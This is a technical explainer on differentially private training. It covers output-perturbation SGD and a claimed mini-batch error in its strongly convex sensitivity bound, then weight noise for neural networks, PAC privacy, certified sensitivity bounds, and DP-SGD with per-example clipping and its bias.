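For example, the loss $\ell(w; z) = \frac{1}{2}\|w - z\|^2$, with records $z$ of length at most 1, has $\gamma = \beta = 1$. The step size is $1/t$, so the weights after $t$ steps are the average of the first $t$ records, and after one pass they are the average of the whole dataset. Replacing one record moves that average by at most $2/m$, whatever the record's position. The gradient $w - z$ can have length 2, so the general formula gives a bound of $4/m$, twice as large.

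Both of the paper's algorithms consist of the same four steps:

1. Draw the initial weights and a permutation of the $m$ positions without looking at the records.
2. Run ordinary SGD for $k$ passes and keep the final weights $w$.
3. Compute the sensitivity $\Delta$ from the formula.
4. Draw a noise vector $\kappa$ scaled to $\Delta$, release $w + \kappa$, and discard everything else.

They differ only in the following settings.

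| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Convex | $\gamma$-strongly convex |
| Step size | Constant, $\eta \le 2/\beta$ | $\min(1/\beta,\ 1/(\gamma t))$ |
| Sensitivity $\Delta$ | $2kL\eta$ | $2L/(\gamma m)$ |
| More passes | Require more noise | Require no more noise |

Either algorithm can use Gaussian noise or noise whose length follows a Gamma distribution. The privacy proof covers any number of passes over the data, but the convergence proof covers only one.

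### What the black box must satisfy

Wu and colleagues treat SGD as a black box, but the sensitivity formulas hold only if the training run inside it meets several conditions.

The rescaling that limits each feature vector to length 1 must treat each record separately, as Collet and colleagues do. If a developer instead divides every record by the largest length in the dataset, replacing the longest record rescales all the others, and the two runs then differ at more than one position.

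The cap on the step size depends on $\beta$, so $\beta$ must be known. Losses with kinks have no finite $\beta$, and for them even a shared step can push the runs apart. For the loss $|w|$ and a step size of 0.01, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.009 and 0.009, and the gap grows ninefold. The hinge loss of support vector machines, a common type of classifier, has a kink. Wu and colleagues replace it with a version rounded over a width set by a parameter $h$, which gives $\beta \le 1/(2h)$. With their choice of $h = 0.1$, the constant step size can be at most 0.4.

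Wang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private SGD with Non-Smooth Losses*, extend output perturbation to the unrounded loss by proving that each step moves two weight vectors apart by only a limited amount. They also let SGD draw a random position at every step. The fixed-seed argument still applies, but the worst seed draws the changed record every time, so the convex bound becomes $2L\eta T$, which is $m$ times larger. They avoid this larger bound by using one that holds with high probability over the draws, and delta must include the probability that it fails.

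For regularised losses, where $L$ is finite only if the weights are bounded, the paper keeps the weights within a ball of radius $R$ by projecting them back whenever they leave it. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so the proof still holds. But projection takes place inside the training loop, and Collet and colleagues report that they had to write their own implementation of logistic regression because of it and the prescribed step sizes. Wu and colleagues did not have to, because Bismarck, the database training system they used, already supported projection.

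The radius also makes the noise larger than necessary. The proposal sets $R = 1/\lambda$, so the constant $L = 1 + \lambda R$ equals 2. But the added term in the recursion is the difference between two gradients at the same weights $w'$, so the regularisation parts $\lambda w'$ cancel. Only the data parts remain, and each has length at most 1. The sensitivity is therefore $2/(\lambda m)$ instead of $4/(\lambda m)$, and half the noise is enough.

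The settings $k$, $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $b$ must not leak information about the records either. A developer can choose them on public data or with a private selection procedure. The procedure Wu and colleagues use splits the data into $l + 1$ parts, trains one private model on each of the first $l$ parts with a different setting, and counts each model's errors $\chi_i$ on the last part. It then picks model $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon \chi_i/2}$. Replacing one record in the last part changes each count by at most 1, so it changes each selection probability by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The parts do not overlap, so each record's privacy loss is counted only once. However, the split leaves less training data for each model. With six settings to compare, each model trains on a seventh of the records.

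#### Two extensions that fail

Since the noise in Algorithm 2 does not depend on the number of passes $k$, Wu and colleagues suggest training until the error stops falling, or until a maximum number of passes, and then adding the noise. This violates the first premise, because the number of passes would then depend on the data. The run on $D$ might stop after five passes and the run on $D'$ after six, but the bound holds only for runs of equal length. During the sixth pass the weights can move by up to $\ln(6/5)\,L/\gamma \approx 0.18\,L/\gamma$. For $m = 10{,}000$, that is about 900 times the sensitivity $2L/(\gamma m)$. A model close to convergence moves much less, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Fixing $k$ in advance avoids the problem.

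The paper's treatment of averaged weights has a similar gap. Some developers release the average of the weights from all SGD iterates because it fluctuates less than the last iterate. Wu and colleagues argue that averaging cannot raise the sensitivity, since the distance between the two runs never shrinks during training. That is true of the bound for Algorithm 1, but in Algorithm 2 the distance is largest just after SGD processes the changed record.

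The averaging example shows the size of the error. If the first record changes by 2, the weights after step $t$ change by $2/t$, and the average over one pass changes by

$$\frac{2}{m}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\Big) .$$

For $m = 10{,}000$ this is $19.6/m$, almost five times the $4/m$ bound given by the formula. The last iterate stays within the bound, so Algorithm 2 is safe when it releases only the last iterate. Drawing a fresh permutation for every pass is also safe in both algorithms, because SGD still processes each record once per pass.

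### Mini-batches in the convex case, with a worked example

With mini-batches of $b$ records, each update is the average of $b$ individual steps. At most one of these steps involves the changed record and adds $2L\eta$ to the gap. The others use shared records and add nothing. The average therefore adds at most $2L\eta/b$, and the sensitivity of Algorithm 1 falls to

$$\Delta = \frac{2kL\eta}{b} .$$

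This gain holds for a fixed step size, but a pass now makes only $m/b$ updates instead of $m$. If the developer compensates by multiplying the step size by $b$, the sensitivity returns to $2kL\eta$.

Consider logistic regression without regularisation on $m = 10{,}000$ records with $d = 50$ features. Let $b = 50$, $k = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$, which equals $1/\sqrt{m}$. The constants are $L = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, so the step size is far below its limit of 2. A pass takes 200 steps and the whole run 2,000. The sensitivity is

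$$\Delta = \frac{2 \times 10 \times 1 \times 0.01}{50} = 0.004 .$$

For epsilon = 0.5 and delta = $10^{-6}$, the classical rule requires a noise multiplier of $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25 \times 10^6)}/0.5 = 10.6$. The standard deviation of the noise on each weight is therefore $\sigma = 10.6 \times 0.004 = 0.042$, and the noise vector has a typical length of $0.042\sqrt{50} = 0.30$. The exact condition lowers the multiplier to 8.06.

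| Noise for $\Delta = 0.004$ and epsilon = 0.5 | Standard deviation per weight | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, classical rule, delta = $10^{-6}$ | 0.042 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian, exact condition, delta = $10^{-6}$ | 0.032 | 0.23 |
| Gamma-length, delta = 0 | 0.057 | 0.40 |

The noise usually changes a single prediction by much less than its length of 0.30. The model scores an example by $\langle w, x \rangle$, and Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.042$ shifts that score by a normal variable with standard deviation $0.042\|x\|$. This is at most 0.042 because $\|x\| \le 1$. The logistic loss changes by no more than the score does. For comparison, the loss of a model with all weights at zero is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

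Without mini-batches, the same ten passes and step size would give a sensitivity of 0.2 and noise of length 15. The good result here comes mostly from taking 2,000 small steps instead of 100,000.

Full gradient descent uses all the records at every step, so $b = m$, and its sensitivity after $k$ steps is at most $2kL\eta/m$. In *Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues developed output perturbation for this algorithm at almost the same time as the bolt-on paper, also building on the work of Hardt and colleagues. Their bound is $3kL\eta/m$, which is 50% larger because they apply the recursion to squared distances.

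### Why mini-batches do not help in the strongly convex case

Wu and colleagues state that mini-batches improve all their sensitivity bounds by a factor of $b$, and they divide by $b$ for both algorithms in their experiments. This division is an error for Algorithm 2, which uses decreasing steps.

Their calculation for a single step is correct: the changed record adds $2L\eta_t/b$. But the formula $2L/(\gamma m)$ came from a run of $km$ steps, and with mini-batches the run has only $T = km/b$. If SGD meets the changed record at step $s$, the record now adds at most $2L/(\gamma s b)$. The later steps again shrink this by the factor $s/T$, which leaves

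$$\frac{2L}{\gamma s b} \cdot \frac{s}{T} = \frac{2L}{\gamma b T} = \frac{2L}{\gamma k m} .$$

This equals the contribution without mini-batches. Adding up $k$ passes gives $2L/(\gamma m)$, so a larger $b$ does not improve the bound. Averaging over the batch makes the first push $b$ times smaller, but the step size $1/(\gamma t)$ falls $b$ times more slowly over the data, so the step at each record is $b$ times as large.

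The plain average confirms this. With batches of 50 and step size $1/t$, the weights after a full pass are still the average of all 10,000 records, and replacing one record can move them by $2/m$. The paper's divided bound would be $4/(50m)$, which is 25 times too small.

Regularised logistic regression, the paper's main model, also violates the divided bound. Take a single feature, with $\lambda = 0.01$, $m = 10{,}000$, $b = 50$ and $k = 10$. All records but one have the feature value 0, so they only pull the weight towards zero through the regularisation. The remaining record has the value 1, and its label is +1 in one dataset and −1 in the other. When the weight is near zero, this record's gradient has length about 1/2, so it contributes about $0.5/(\gamma k m) = 0.0005$ per pass. Starting from zero, the weight reaches about 0.005 after ten passes in one run and −0.005 in the other, a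 gap of 0.01. With the paper's $L = 2$, the divided bound is 0.0008, less than a tenth of the gap. The undivided bound is 0.04, or 0.02 after the regularisation terms cancel, and both values are larger than the gap.

A comparison with the exact minimiser leads to the same conclusion. As the number of passes grows, SGD with these decreasing steps approaches the minimiser, which does not depend on the batch size. So a bound that holds for any number of passes cannot fall below the minimiser's sensitivity, however large the batches are.

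Chen and colleagues derive a bound for strongly convex losses with mini-batches and a constant step size that counts the steps correctly. In the notation used here, and for $\eta \le 1/\beta$, their Proposition 2 gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{2\eta L}{b\,\big(1 - (1 - \eta\gamma)^{m/b}\big)} .$$

The exponent $m/b$ is the number of steps in a pass. The corresponding formula of Wu and colleagues for single records has exponent $m$, and dividing it by $b$ without changing the exponent repeats the error. For $\eta = \gamma = 0.01$, $L = 1$, $m = 10{,}000$ and $b = 50$, that division gives 0.0006, whereas the correct expression gives 0.020. Since $1 - (1 - \eta\gamma)^{m/b}$ is never larger than $\eta\gamma m/b$, the bound of Chen and colleagues is at least $2L/(\gamma m)$ for every batch size. For full batches and the step size $2/(\beta + \gamma)$, they obtain exactly $2L/(\gamma m)$. Dividing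 by $b = m$ would give $2L/(\gamma m^2)$, which is $m$ times smaller.

#### What the error means for existing results

When Gamma-length noise is $b$ times too small, the proof supports only an epsilon $b$ times the stated one. Wu and colleagues used $b = 50$ in their main accuracy tests. On MNIST they state epsilons from 0.1 to 4, but for the strongly convex models without a delta, the corrected bound supports only 5 to 200. Using the smaller $L$ reduces this range to 2.5 to 100. Their convex results keep the stated guarantee because the division by $b$ is valid in that case.

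The correction also changes the choice between the two algorithms. In the worked example, Algorithm 1 has a sensitivity of 0.004 after ten passes. Algorithm 2 with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $L = 1$ has a sensitivity of 0.02, five times as much. The divided formula would have given 0.0004. At the example's step size, Algorithm 1 would reach 0.02 only after 50 passes. Stronger regularisation reduces the noise in Algorithm 2 but also pulls the weights towards zero.

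Collet and colleagues chose the strongly convex algorithm with mini-batches because of the claimed gain. They worked with Bluecore, a company that predicts which customers of online shops will soon buy something, and wanted to train models for new shops on the data of existing ones. Another weakness of their method is that, after the last step, they rescale the weights to length exactly $R$, even if the weights are shorter, to make the noise relatively smaller. Stretching short vectors also widens the gap between two runs. In the one-feature example, with $R = 100$, weights of 0.005 and −0.005 would become 100 and −100, and noise scaled to the original sensitivity would be far too small to hide the difference.

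Georgian, an investment firm whose researchers worked on the Bluecore project, then added the bolt-on approach to TensorFlow Privacy, Google's open-source library for private training. Georgian's *Why We're Collaborating with Google in TensorFlow Privacy* describes the contribution as support for logistic regression and support vector machines. A conference notice from O'Reilly (2019) lists a talk on it by Chang Liu and Ji Chao Zhang, two co-authors of the Bluecore study. The sensitivity formula in any implementation of the strongly convex algorithm is worth checking, because if the batch size appears in the denominator next to $\gamma m$, the noise is too small by a factor of the batch size.

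## Weight noise for neural networks: why the sensitivity bound fails

The bolt-on proof turns a bound $\Delta$ on the gap between two runs into a privacy guarantee. This step works for any model, but the formula for $\Delta$ requires a convex loss. For the non-convex losses of neural networks, the same argument gives a $\Delta$ far too large to use.

### How the gap between two runs can grow

The proof uses convexity to show that a step on a shared record never pushes two runs apart. Without convexity, only $\beta$-smoothness remains, which limits the difference $u$ between the two gradients to $\beta\|w - w'\|$. By the triangle inequality,

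$$\|G(w) - G(w')\| \le \|w - w'\| + \eta\|u\| \le (1 + \eta\beta)\,\|w - w'\| .$$

Each shared step can therefore multiply the gap by up to $1 + \eta\beta$. With $\eta\beta = 0.01$, the gap can grow by 1% per step, and over 10,000 steps by a factor of $1.01^{10{,}000} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{43}$.

The logistic regression example in the previous section took 2,000 steps with $\eta = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and mini-batches of 50, and its sensitivity was 0.004. For a non-convex loss with the same constants, the changed record still adds at most 0.0004 to the gap in each pass, but later steps could multiply the first of these additions by more than 400 million. The sensitivity bound over all ten passes is about 200,000, so the noise on each weight would have a standard deviation of more than a million.

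These figures are upper bounds on the sensitivity. The gap grows by the full factor only where the loss curves downwards as sharply as $\beta$ allows, and real runs also pass through regions where the gap shrinks. Still, a tiny gap can become a large one. For example, suppose a single weight has the loss $(w^2 - 1)^2/4$, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Both runs start at 0, and the changed record moves the weight to $10^{-6}$ in one run and $-10^{-6}$ in the other. With a step size of 0.01, the weights reach about 0.7 and −0.7 after some 1,400 steps and then settle at different minima, by which point the gap between them has grown a millionfold.

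Smaller steps limit both the growth and the training. The total factor is at most $e^{\beta S}$, where $S$ is the sum of all step sizes. To keep it below $e \approx 2.7$, the developer needs $S < 1/\beta$, which in the example allows 100 steps instead of 2,000. Even then, the bound requires values for $\beta$ and $L$, which developers of neural networks rarely have.

The exponential bound supports Abadi and colleagues' objection to adding worst-case noise to the final weights. In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2022) still describe finding a tight sensitivity bound for SGD on neural networks as an open problem.

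### Confining the weights to a ball

A developer can bound the sensitivity of any model by projecting its final weights into a ball of radius $R$. Two points in the ball are at most $2R$ apart, so the sensitivity is at most $2R$, whatever the loss function or training method. The differential privacy guarantee is then valid.

However, the noise vector is far longer than the weight vector. At epsilon = 0.5 and delta = $10^{-5}$, the noise multiplier is 7.03, so each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of $14R$, and the noise vector has a typical length of $14R\sqrt{d}$. For a network with $d = 24{,}790$ weights, that is about $2{,}200R$, while the weight vector's length is at most $R$. A smaller $R$ does not help, because it shrinks the weights and the noise equally. More training data does not help either, because the bound assumes that one record could replace the entire model.

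Weakening the privacy guarantee by raising $\varepsilon$ does not make the method usable. By Balle and Wang's lower bound, $\sigma$ must be at least $2R/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ for large $\varepsilon$, so the norm of the noise is at most $R$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $2d$, which is about 50,000 for the same network.

SGD also stays within a ball without any projection if the gradients are bounded. If no gradient is longer than $L$, each run moves at most $\eta L$ per step, so two runs with the same starting point are at most $2\eta L T$ apart after $T$ steps. For the example above, this gives 40, which is far below 200,000 but still 10,000 times the convex bound. A developer can enforce the limit by clipping the averaged gradient of each mini-batch, which Abadi and colleagues note is common in deep learning for reasons unrelated to privacy. But the noise would still be $14\sqrt{d}$ times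 as long as the greatest distance training could move the weights.

### Training only a convex last layer

A neural network classifier usually ends in a linear layer, which computes scores from the features that the earlier layers extract. If a developer trains the earlier layers on public data and then freezes them, only the last layer depends on private records. Training that layer with the logistic loss is logistic regression on the features. The loss is convex in that layer's weights, so the bolt-on proof holds again.

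Suppose a frozen text encoder turns each review into 768 features, and the developer rescales each feature vector separately to length at most 1. With the example's settings, the sensitivity is again 0.004. At epsilon = 0.5 and delta = $10^{-5}$, each weight needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.028, and the resulting noise in any review's score has a standard deviation of at most 0.028.

This guarantee covers the private records used to train the last layer, but not the public data used to learn the features. The features must not depend on private records. If a developer fine-tunes the encoder on those records, or uses them to choose a projection to fewer dimensions, replacing one record can change the features of all the others, and the proof fails.

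The developer can instead adapt the features with a differentially private method and add up the privacy losses of the two stages. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) used DP-SGD to fine-tune a sentence encoder on 62,349 sentences from SST-2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They then released a last layer of 18 weights once, with noise scaled to a certified bound of the kind described below. Accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the 94.3% reached by fine-tuning without privacy. Using DP-SGD for the whole model was better in most settings, but the two-stage method was better with 10,000 training sentences.

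A frozen network's performance depends on how well its public features suit the private task. They often suit it well enough. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) cites work in which small classifiers on fixed features often outperformed networks trained privately from end to end.

### PAC privacy: noise from repeated runs

Xiao and Devadas avoid the sensitivity bound by changing the definition of privacy. The developer has a pool of records and trains on a secret random subset $X$. The attacker knows the pool, the sampling rule and the training algorithm, and sees the released weights. The attacker then tries to infer something about $X$, such as whether it contains a given record. The release is PAC ("probably approximately correct") private if no attacker succeeds with more than a stated probability.

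The proof limits the attacker's success through the mutual information between $X$ and the release, which measures how much the release reveals about $X$. For a deterministic training algorithm with Gaussian noise, the mutual information is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\det\!\big(I + \Sigma_w \Sigma_B^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance matrix of the trained weights over random subsets and $\Sigma_B$ is that of the noise. The developer can estimate $\Sigma_w$ without analysing the training algorithm:

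1. Draw a random subset, train on it and record the weights. Repeat this many times.
2. Find the directions in which the weights vary, and their variances $\lambda_i$.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the released weights, with more noise in the directions of larger variance.

To keep the mutual information below $v$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the expected squared length of the noise is $\big(\sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\big)^2/(2v)$, plus a margin for estimation error. Directions in which the weights barely vary need hardly any noise, so the length of the noise need not grow with $\sqrt{d}$.

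Xiao and Devadas tested the method on a three-layer network with 24,790 weights. They trained it on random halves of the 70,000 MNIST digits with 1,500 steps of full gradient descent. Noise with an expected length of 3.7 kept the mutual information below 1 nat and lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

A second example shows how the amount of noise depends on what the developer knows. For the average of about 30,000 colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the simulation gave noise of length 0.28. Worst-case noise for the same limit on mutual information had length 17.7 when calculated from the known sensitivity of an average, and about 2,200 when calculated only from a bound on the output's length, as in the ball method.

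#### How the guarantee differs from differential privacy

A limit of 1 nat protects the average record well but not every record. Whether a record is in a random half of the pool is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information, so a release could reveal one record's membership completely without exceeding the limit. Suppose a training algorithm returns 1 if a particular record is present and −1 otherwise. The output has variance 1, so for $v = 1$ the formula gives noise with variance 1/2. An attacker who looks only at the sign of the noisy output can then guess correctly whether the record is present 92% of the time.

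Nothing leaks about the other records in this example. In general, if each of 70,000 records enters the subset independently with probability 1/2, the leaks about individual records add up to at most 1 nat. An attacker who targets a random record and knows nothing else about the subset is right at most 50.3% of the time. Differential privacy limits the attacker's success for every record, including the most unusual one.

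A smaller limit protects individual records better. At 0.01 nats, an attacker is right about any given record at most 57% of the time. But the length of the noise grows as $v^{-1/2}$, as *PAC to the Future* (2026) notes, so the MNIST network would need noise of length 37 instead of 3.7. This protection is an average over random subsets of the simulated pool, whereas differential privacy covers every possible dataset. The subset must also remain secret. A record that is always included gets no membership protection.

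The simulation can take a lot of computation because, in the theorem behind the method, the number of training runs must grow at least in proportion to the number of weights to keep the same precision. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) describes a more efficient procedure by Sridhar and colleagues, which estimates only the variance along each of a chosen set of directions. The paper also notes that in neural networks, random seeds and arbitrary encodings can make the output vary for reasons unrelated to the data, and the noise grows to cover that variation too. Regularisation and a standard form for the outputs reduce the effect.

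Sridhar and colleagues applied their procedure to k-means clustering, support vector machines, principal component analysis and random forests, according to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026). These models are much simpler than deep networks. The 24,790-weight network shows that the simulation can work for a non-convex model, but it is weak evidence that the simulation would work for models with millions of weights.

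### Certified bounds on the reachable weights

Abstract gradient training keeps the standard definition of differential privacy and computes a bound for the dataset in use. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues developed it in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) to find every set of weights that training could reach if up to $n$ records changed. Like the bolt-on proof, the basic method fixes the initial weights and the order of the data.

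The method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Both limits start at the initial value, and each step then widens the interval as follows:

1. For each example in the mini-batch, compute limits on its gradient over all weights within the current intervals. Training truncates every coordinate of a gradient to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.
2. For each coordinate, add the $b - n$ largest upper limits and $n\tau$ for the replaced records, then divide by $b$. This is the largest possible average gradient. The smallest follows in the same way.
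3. Subtract $\eta$ times the largest gradient from the lower limit of the weight, and $\eta$ times the smallest gradient from the upper limit.

After the last step, the intervals provably contain the result of training on any dataset that differs from the actual one in up to $n$ records.

The intervals are often much wider than necessary because the calculation ignores the connection between a weight and its gradient. For a convex loss of one weight with curvature $a$, a shared step multiplies the true gap by $1 - \eta a$ but the interval's width by $1 + \eta a$. Interval arithmetic therefore produces exponential growth even for losses where the bolt-on proof avoids it. Truncation eventually stops the exponential growth, since no step can widen an interval by more than $2\eta\tau$.

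Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, measured the loss of precision on a support vector machine with 10 weights, trained on 128 points for 14 steps. They computed how far the weights could move if one label changed:

| Method | Total width of the 10 intervals | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
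| Exact optimisation of the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The exact limits matched the result of trying every possible label change, so interval arithmetic overestimated the total width by a factor of 22. In further tests by Sosnin and colleagues, interval arithmetic gave weaker guarantees for wider and deeper networks and for larger step sizes, and stronger guarantees for larger mini-batches.

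#### From local sensitivity to private predictions

The reachable weights give a bound on the local sensitivity, and noise scaled to local sensitivity can itself reveal a record, as the example of the median showed. Wicker and colleagues therefore use smooth sensitivity, which also takes account of more distant datasets:

$$S(D) = \max_{k \ge 0}\, e^{-sk} A_k(D).$$

Here $A_k(D)$ is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset that differs from $D$ in up to $k$ records. The smooth sensitivities of neighbouring datasets differ by at most a factor of $e^s$, so for a small enough $s$ the amount of noise reveals little.

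They applied this to private prediction, in which the weights stay secret and the developer adds noise to each answer. A yes-or-no prediction has a sensitivity of at most 1. If the certificate proves that changing up to 50 records cannot alter the answer, the smooth sensitivity is at most $e^{-50s}$, which is 0.13 at epsilon = 1 and delta = $10^{-5}$.

One of their models had 100 hidden units and took 768 features from the language model GPT-2, which makes about 77,000 weights. It classified film reviews with nearly 80% accuracy, and they certified that some predictions would stay the same if up to 50 records changed. A training run took 55 seconds instead of 25. In a test on retinal scans, the smaller noise kept accuracy high at epsilons up to ten times lower than was possible with noise scaled to a sensitivity of 1. Each guarantee covers a single answer, so the privacy loss grows with the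 number of queries, and the developer cannot publish the model.

#### Releasing the weights themselves

Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to the weights. They add up the certified ranges of all coordinates and release the final weights once with Laplace noise, or with Cauchy noise if delta is 0. The number of weights $d$ affects the bound in two ways. Each weight adds its own range to the sum, and for Laplace noise the discount rate $s$ can be at most

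$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2d\,\big(1 + 2\ln(2d/\delta)\big)} .$$

At epsilon = 1 and delta = $10^{-5}$, the factor $e^{-sk}$ for a last layer with 18 weights falls to 0.37 only when k, the number of changed records, reaches about 1,100. For the MNIST network, which has 24,790 weights, k must reach 2.3 million, far more than the number of records in the dataset. The network's smooth sensitivity would therefore be almost as large as if every record could change, which is little better than the bound from confining the weights to a ball.

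The experiments therefore used very small models. For the first five MNIST digits, Ghitu and Wicker trained a linear layer of 45 weights on 28,596 images, each reduced to 8 features. For film reviews, they trained a linear layer on 20,000 reviews, using 8 features from a frozen sentence encoder. With delta = 0, their method matched the accuracy of non-private training at epsilon values of 15 and above on the digits and 5 and above on the reviews. They also tested a 9-weight model on a synthetic dataset of 200 points, with a positive delta. At epsilon = 20, their method beat DP-SGD with the same training settings by more than 0.2 in accuracy. It approached the non-private accuracy of 0.90 only at epsilon = 100.

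That comparison used a simple rule for adding up the privacy loss of DP-SGD, which makes DP-SGD look worse than it is. On the digits and reviews with delta = $10^{-5}$, DP-SGD with the same training settings and exact accounting matched non-private accuracy at epsilon = 1. The certified method is also slower, because each certificate takes about four times as long as ordinary training and a release needs a separate certificate for each of up to ten values of $k$.

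## Noise at every gradient step: how DP-SGD works

DP-SGD adds noise to every gradient update, so it does not need a sensitivity bound for the whole training run. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) points out that this is enough to protect the training data, because the data affects the weights only through the gradients.

### The algorithm

The developer first chooses the number of steps $T$, the step sizes $\eta_t$, the expected batch size $b$, the clipping threshold $C$ and the noise multiplier. Abadi and colleagues write $\sigma$ for the noise multiplier, so the standard deviation of their noise is $\sigma C$. After drawing random initial weights, the algorithm repeats these steps:

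1. Draw a random sample $B_t$ that includes each of the $m$ examples independently with probability $b/m$.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i = \nabla \ell(w_t; z_i)$ for each example in the sample.
3. Clip each gradient to length $C$: $\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \|g_i\|/C)$. Gradients shorter than $C$ stay as they are, and longer ones keep their direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add a noise vector $Z_t$ whose coordinates are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
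6. Divide by $b$ and take a step in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\Big(\sum_{i \in B_t} \bar g_i + Z_t\Big).$$

After $T$ steps, the algorithm returns the last weights, and a privacy accountant computes the total epsilon and delta.

DP-SGD divides by the expected batch size because the actual size is random and can be zero, as *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026) points out. Dividing by the actual size would also weaken the guarantee, because an extra record would change the weight of every other gradient in the average. That record could move an average of $n$ gradients by almost $2C/n$ instead of $C/n$.

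### One step by hand

Suppose a model has two weights, currently (1, 1). Let $C = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $b = 4$, and suppose the random sample happens to contain three examples.

| Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 0.2). If the noise is (0.5, −0.9), the noisy sum is (0.8, −0.7), and dividing by 4 gives (0.2, −0.175). The new weights are (0.98, 1.0175). Ordinary SGD would have averaged the original gradients to (0.9, 0.8) and moved the weights to (0.91, 0.92), so the noise made the second weight increase when it should have decreased.

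In such a small batch, the noise is typically larger than the sum of the clipped gradients. Here the sum has length 0.36, while the noise has a typical length of 1.41. With 1,000 copies of each of the three gradients, the sum would have length 361, and the typical length of the noise would still be 1.41.

### Why clipping works for every model

Removing the first example changes the clipped sum from (0.3, 0.2) to (−0.3, −0.6), a distance of 1. The distance would be the same if that example's gradient were (3000, 4000). In any model, one record adds a vector of length at most $C$ to the sum.

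The privacy proof for DP-SGD treats the current weights $w_t$ as fixed and compares how likely the next noisy gradient is under each of two neighbouring datasets, whereas the bolt-on proof has to track how far apart two training runs drift. A record may have influenced $w_t$, but only through earlier noisy gradients, and the accountant has already included their privacy loss. The DP-SGD proof therefore doesn't require the loss function to be convex or smooth, or a limit on how far a small change in the weights might grow later.

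No Lipschitz constant is necessary either, because clipping enforces a limit of the developer's choice.

The argument requires each gradient to depend on only one record. Batch normalisation, a common network layer, breaks this condition because it rescales each example using averages over the mini-batch, so one record changes the gradients of the others.

Clipping must also come before averaging. Suppose a developer clips only the average gradient of a batch of 250. If the other gradients average $(-2C, 0)$, one example's enormous gradient in the opposite direction can flip the clipped average from $(-C, 0)$ to $(C, 0)$, so the sensitivity is $2C$, however large the batch. Clipping each example's gradient first limits the change in the average to $C/250$, so the same guarantee needs 500 times less noise.

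The tutorial for TensorFlow's privacy library describes a compromise that saves computation by averaging the gradients within small "microbatches" and then clipping each average. But one record can still flip the average of its microbatch, and there are fewer averages to outweigh the noise. With ten examples per microbatch, the noise has to be 20 times as large relative to the update. By default, each microbatch contains one example.

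### Two predecessors

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013) developed a version of SGD that splits the data into disjoint mini-batches and adds noise to each mini-batch's gradient. If the algorithm uses each mini-batch only once, each record affects only one noisy gradient, so the whole run has the same privacy guarantee as a single step. But training then has to stop after one pass over the data.

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) removed this restriction. At each step, its algorithm picks one record at random, adds Gaussian noise to the record's gradient and projects the new weights onto a convex set. With $m$ records it takes about $m^2$ steps, so it uses each record about $m$ times. An observer does not know at which steps a given record was picked, and the privacy proof uses this uncertainty to reduce the privacy loss of each step before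 adding up the losses.

The noise in each step is very large. For 10,000 records, epsilon = 0.5 and delta = $10^{-6}$, Bassily and colleagues' formula gives the noise in each coordinate a standard deviation of about 200 times the Lipschitz constant $L$, the greatest possible length of the gradient. The algorithm relies on 100 million steps to average the noise out. They proved that its error on convex losses is within logarithmic factors of the lowest that any differentially private algorithm can guarantee.

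Convexity matters only for that accuracy result, since their privacy proof relies on $L$ alone. Abadi and colleagues replaced $L$ with a clipping threshold, which let them apply the method to neural networks. They also used mini-batches and a tighter way of adding up the privacy loss.

### The bias from clipping

Clipping can make SGD settle in the wrong place, even without noise. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a case with a single weight $x$ and three training examples whose losses are $\frac{1}{2}(x - a_i)^2$, with $a_i$ equal to −3, −3 and 9. The average loss is lowest at $x = 1$, where the gradients 4, 4 and −8 cancel. Clipping to $C = 1$ turns them into 1, 1 and −1, so their average is 1/3 and SGD moves away from the minimum. It settles near $x = -2.5$, where the clipped gradients 0.5, 0.5 and −1 cancel. The average loss there is 22.1,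 compared with 16 at the minimum.

Taking smaller steps does not remove this error. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, proved that SGD with clipping is guaranteed only to reach a region where the true gradient's length is on the order of $\min(s, s^2/C)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual gradients around their mean, and that no better general guarantee is possible. In the three-example case, $s$ is 5.7 and the true gradient at the resting point has length 3.5.

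Koloskova and colleagues found no such bias when the algorithm clips the gradient of the whole dataset, because this shortens the gradient without changing its direction. But DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately, so the bias remains even if every step uses all the data.

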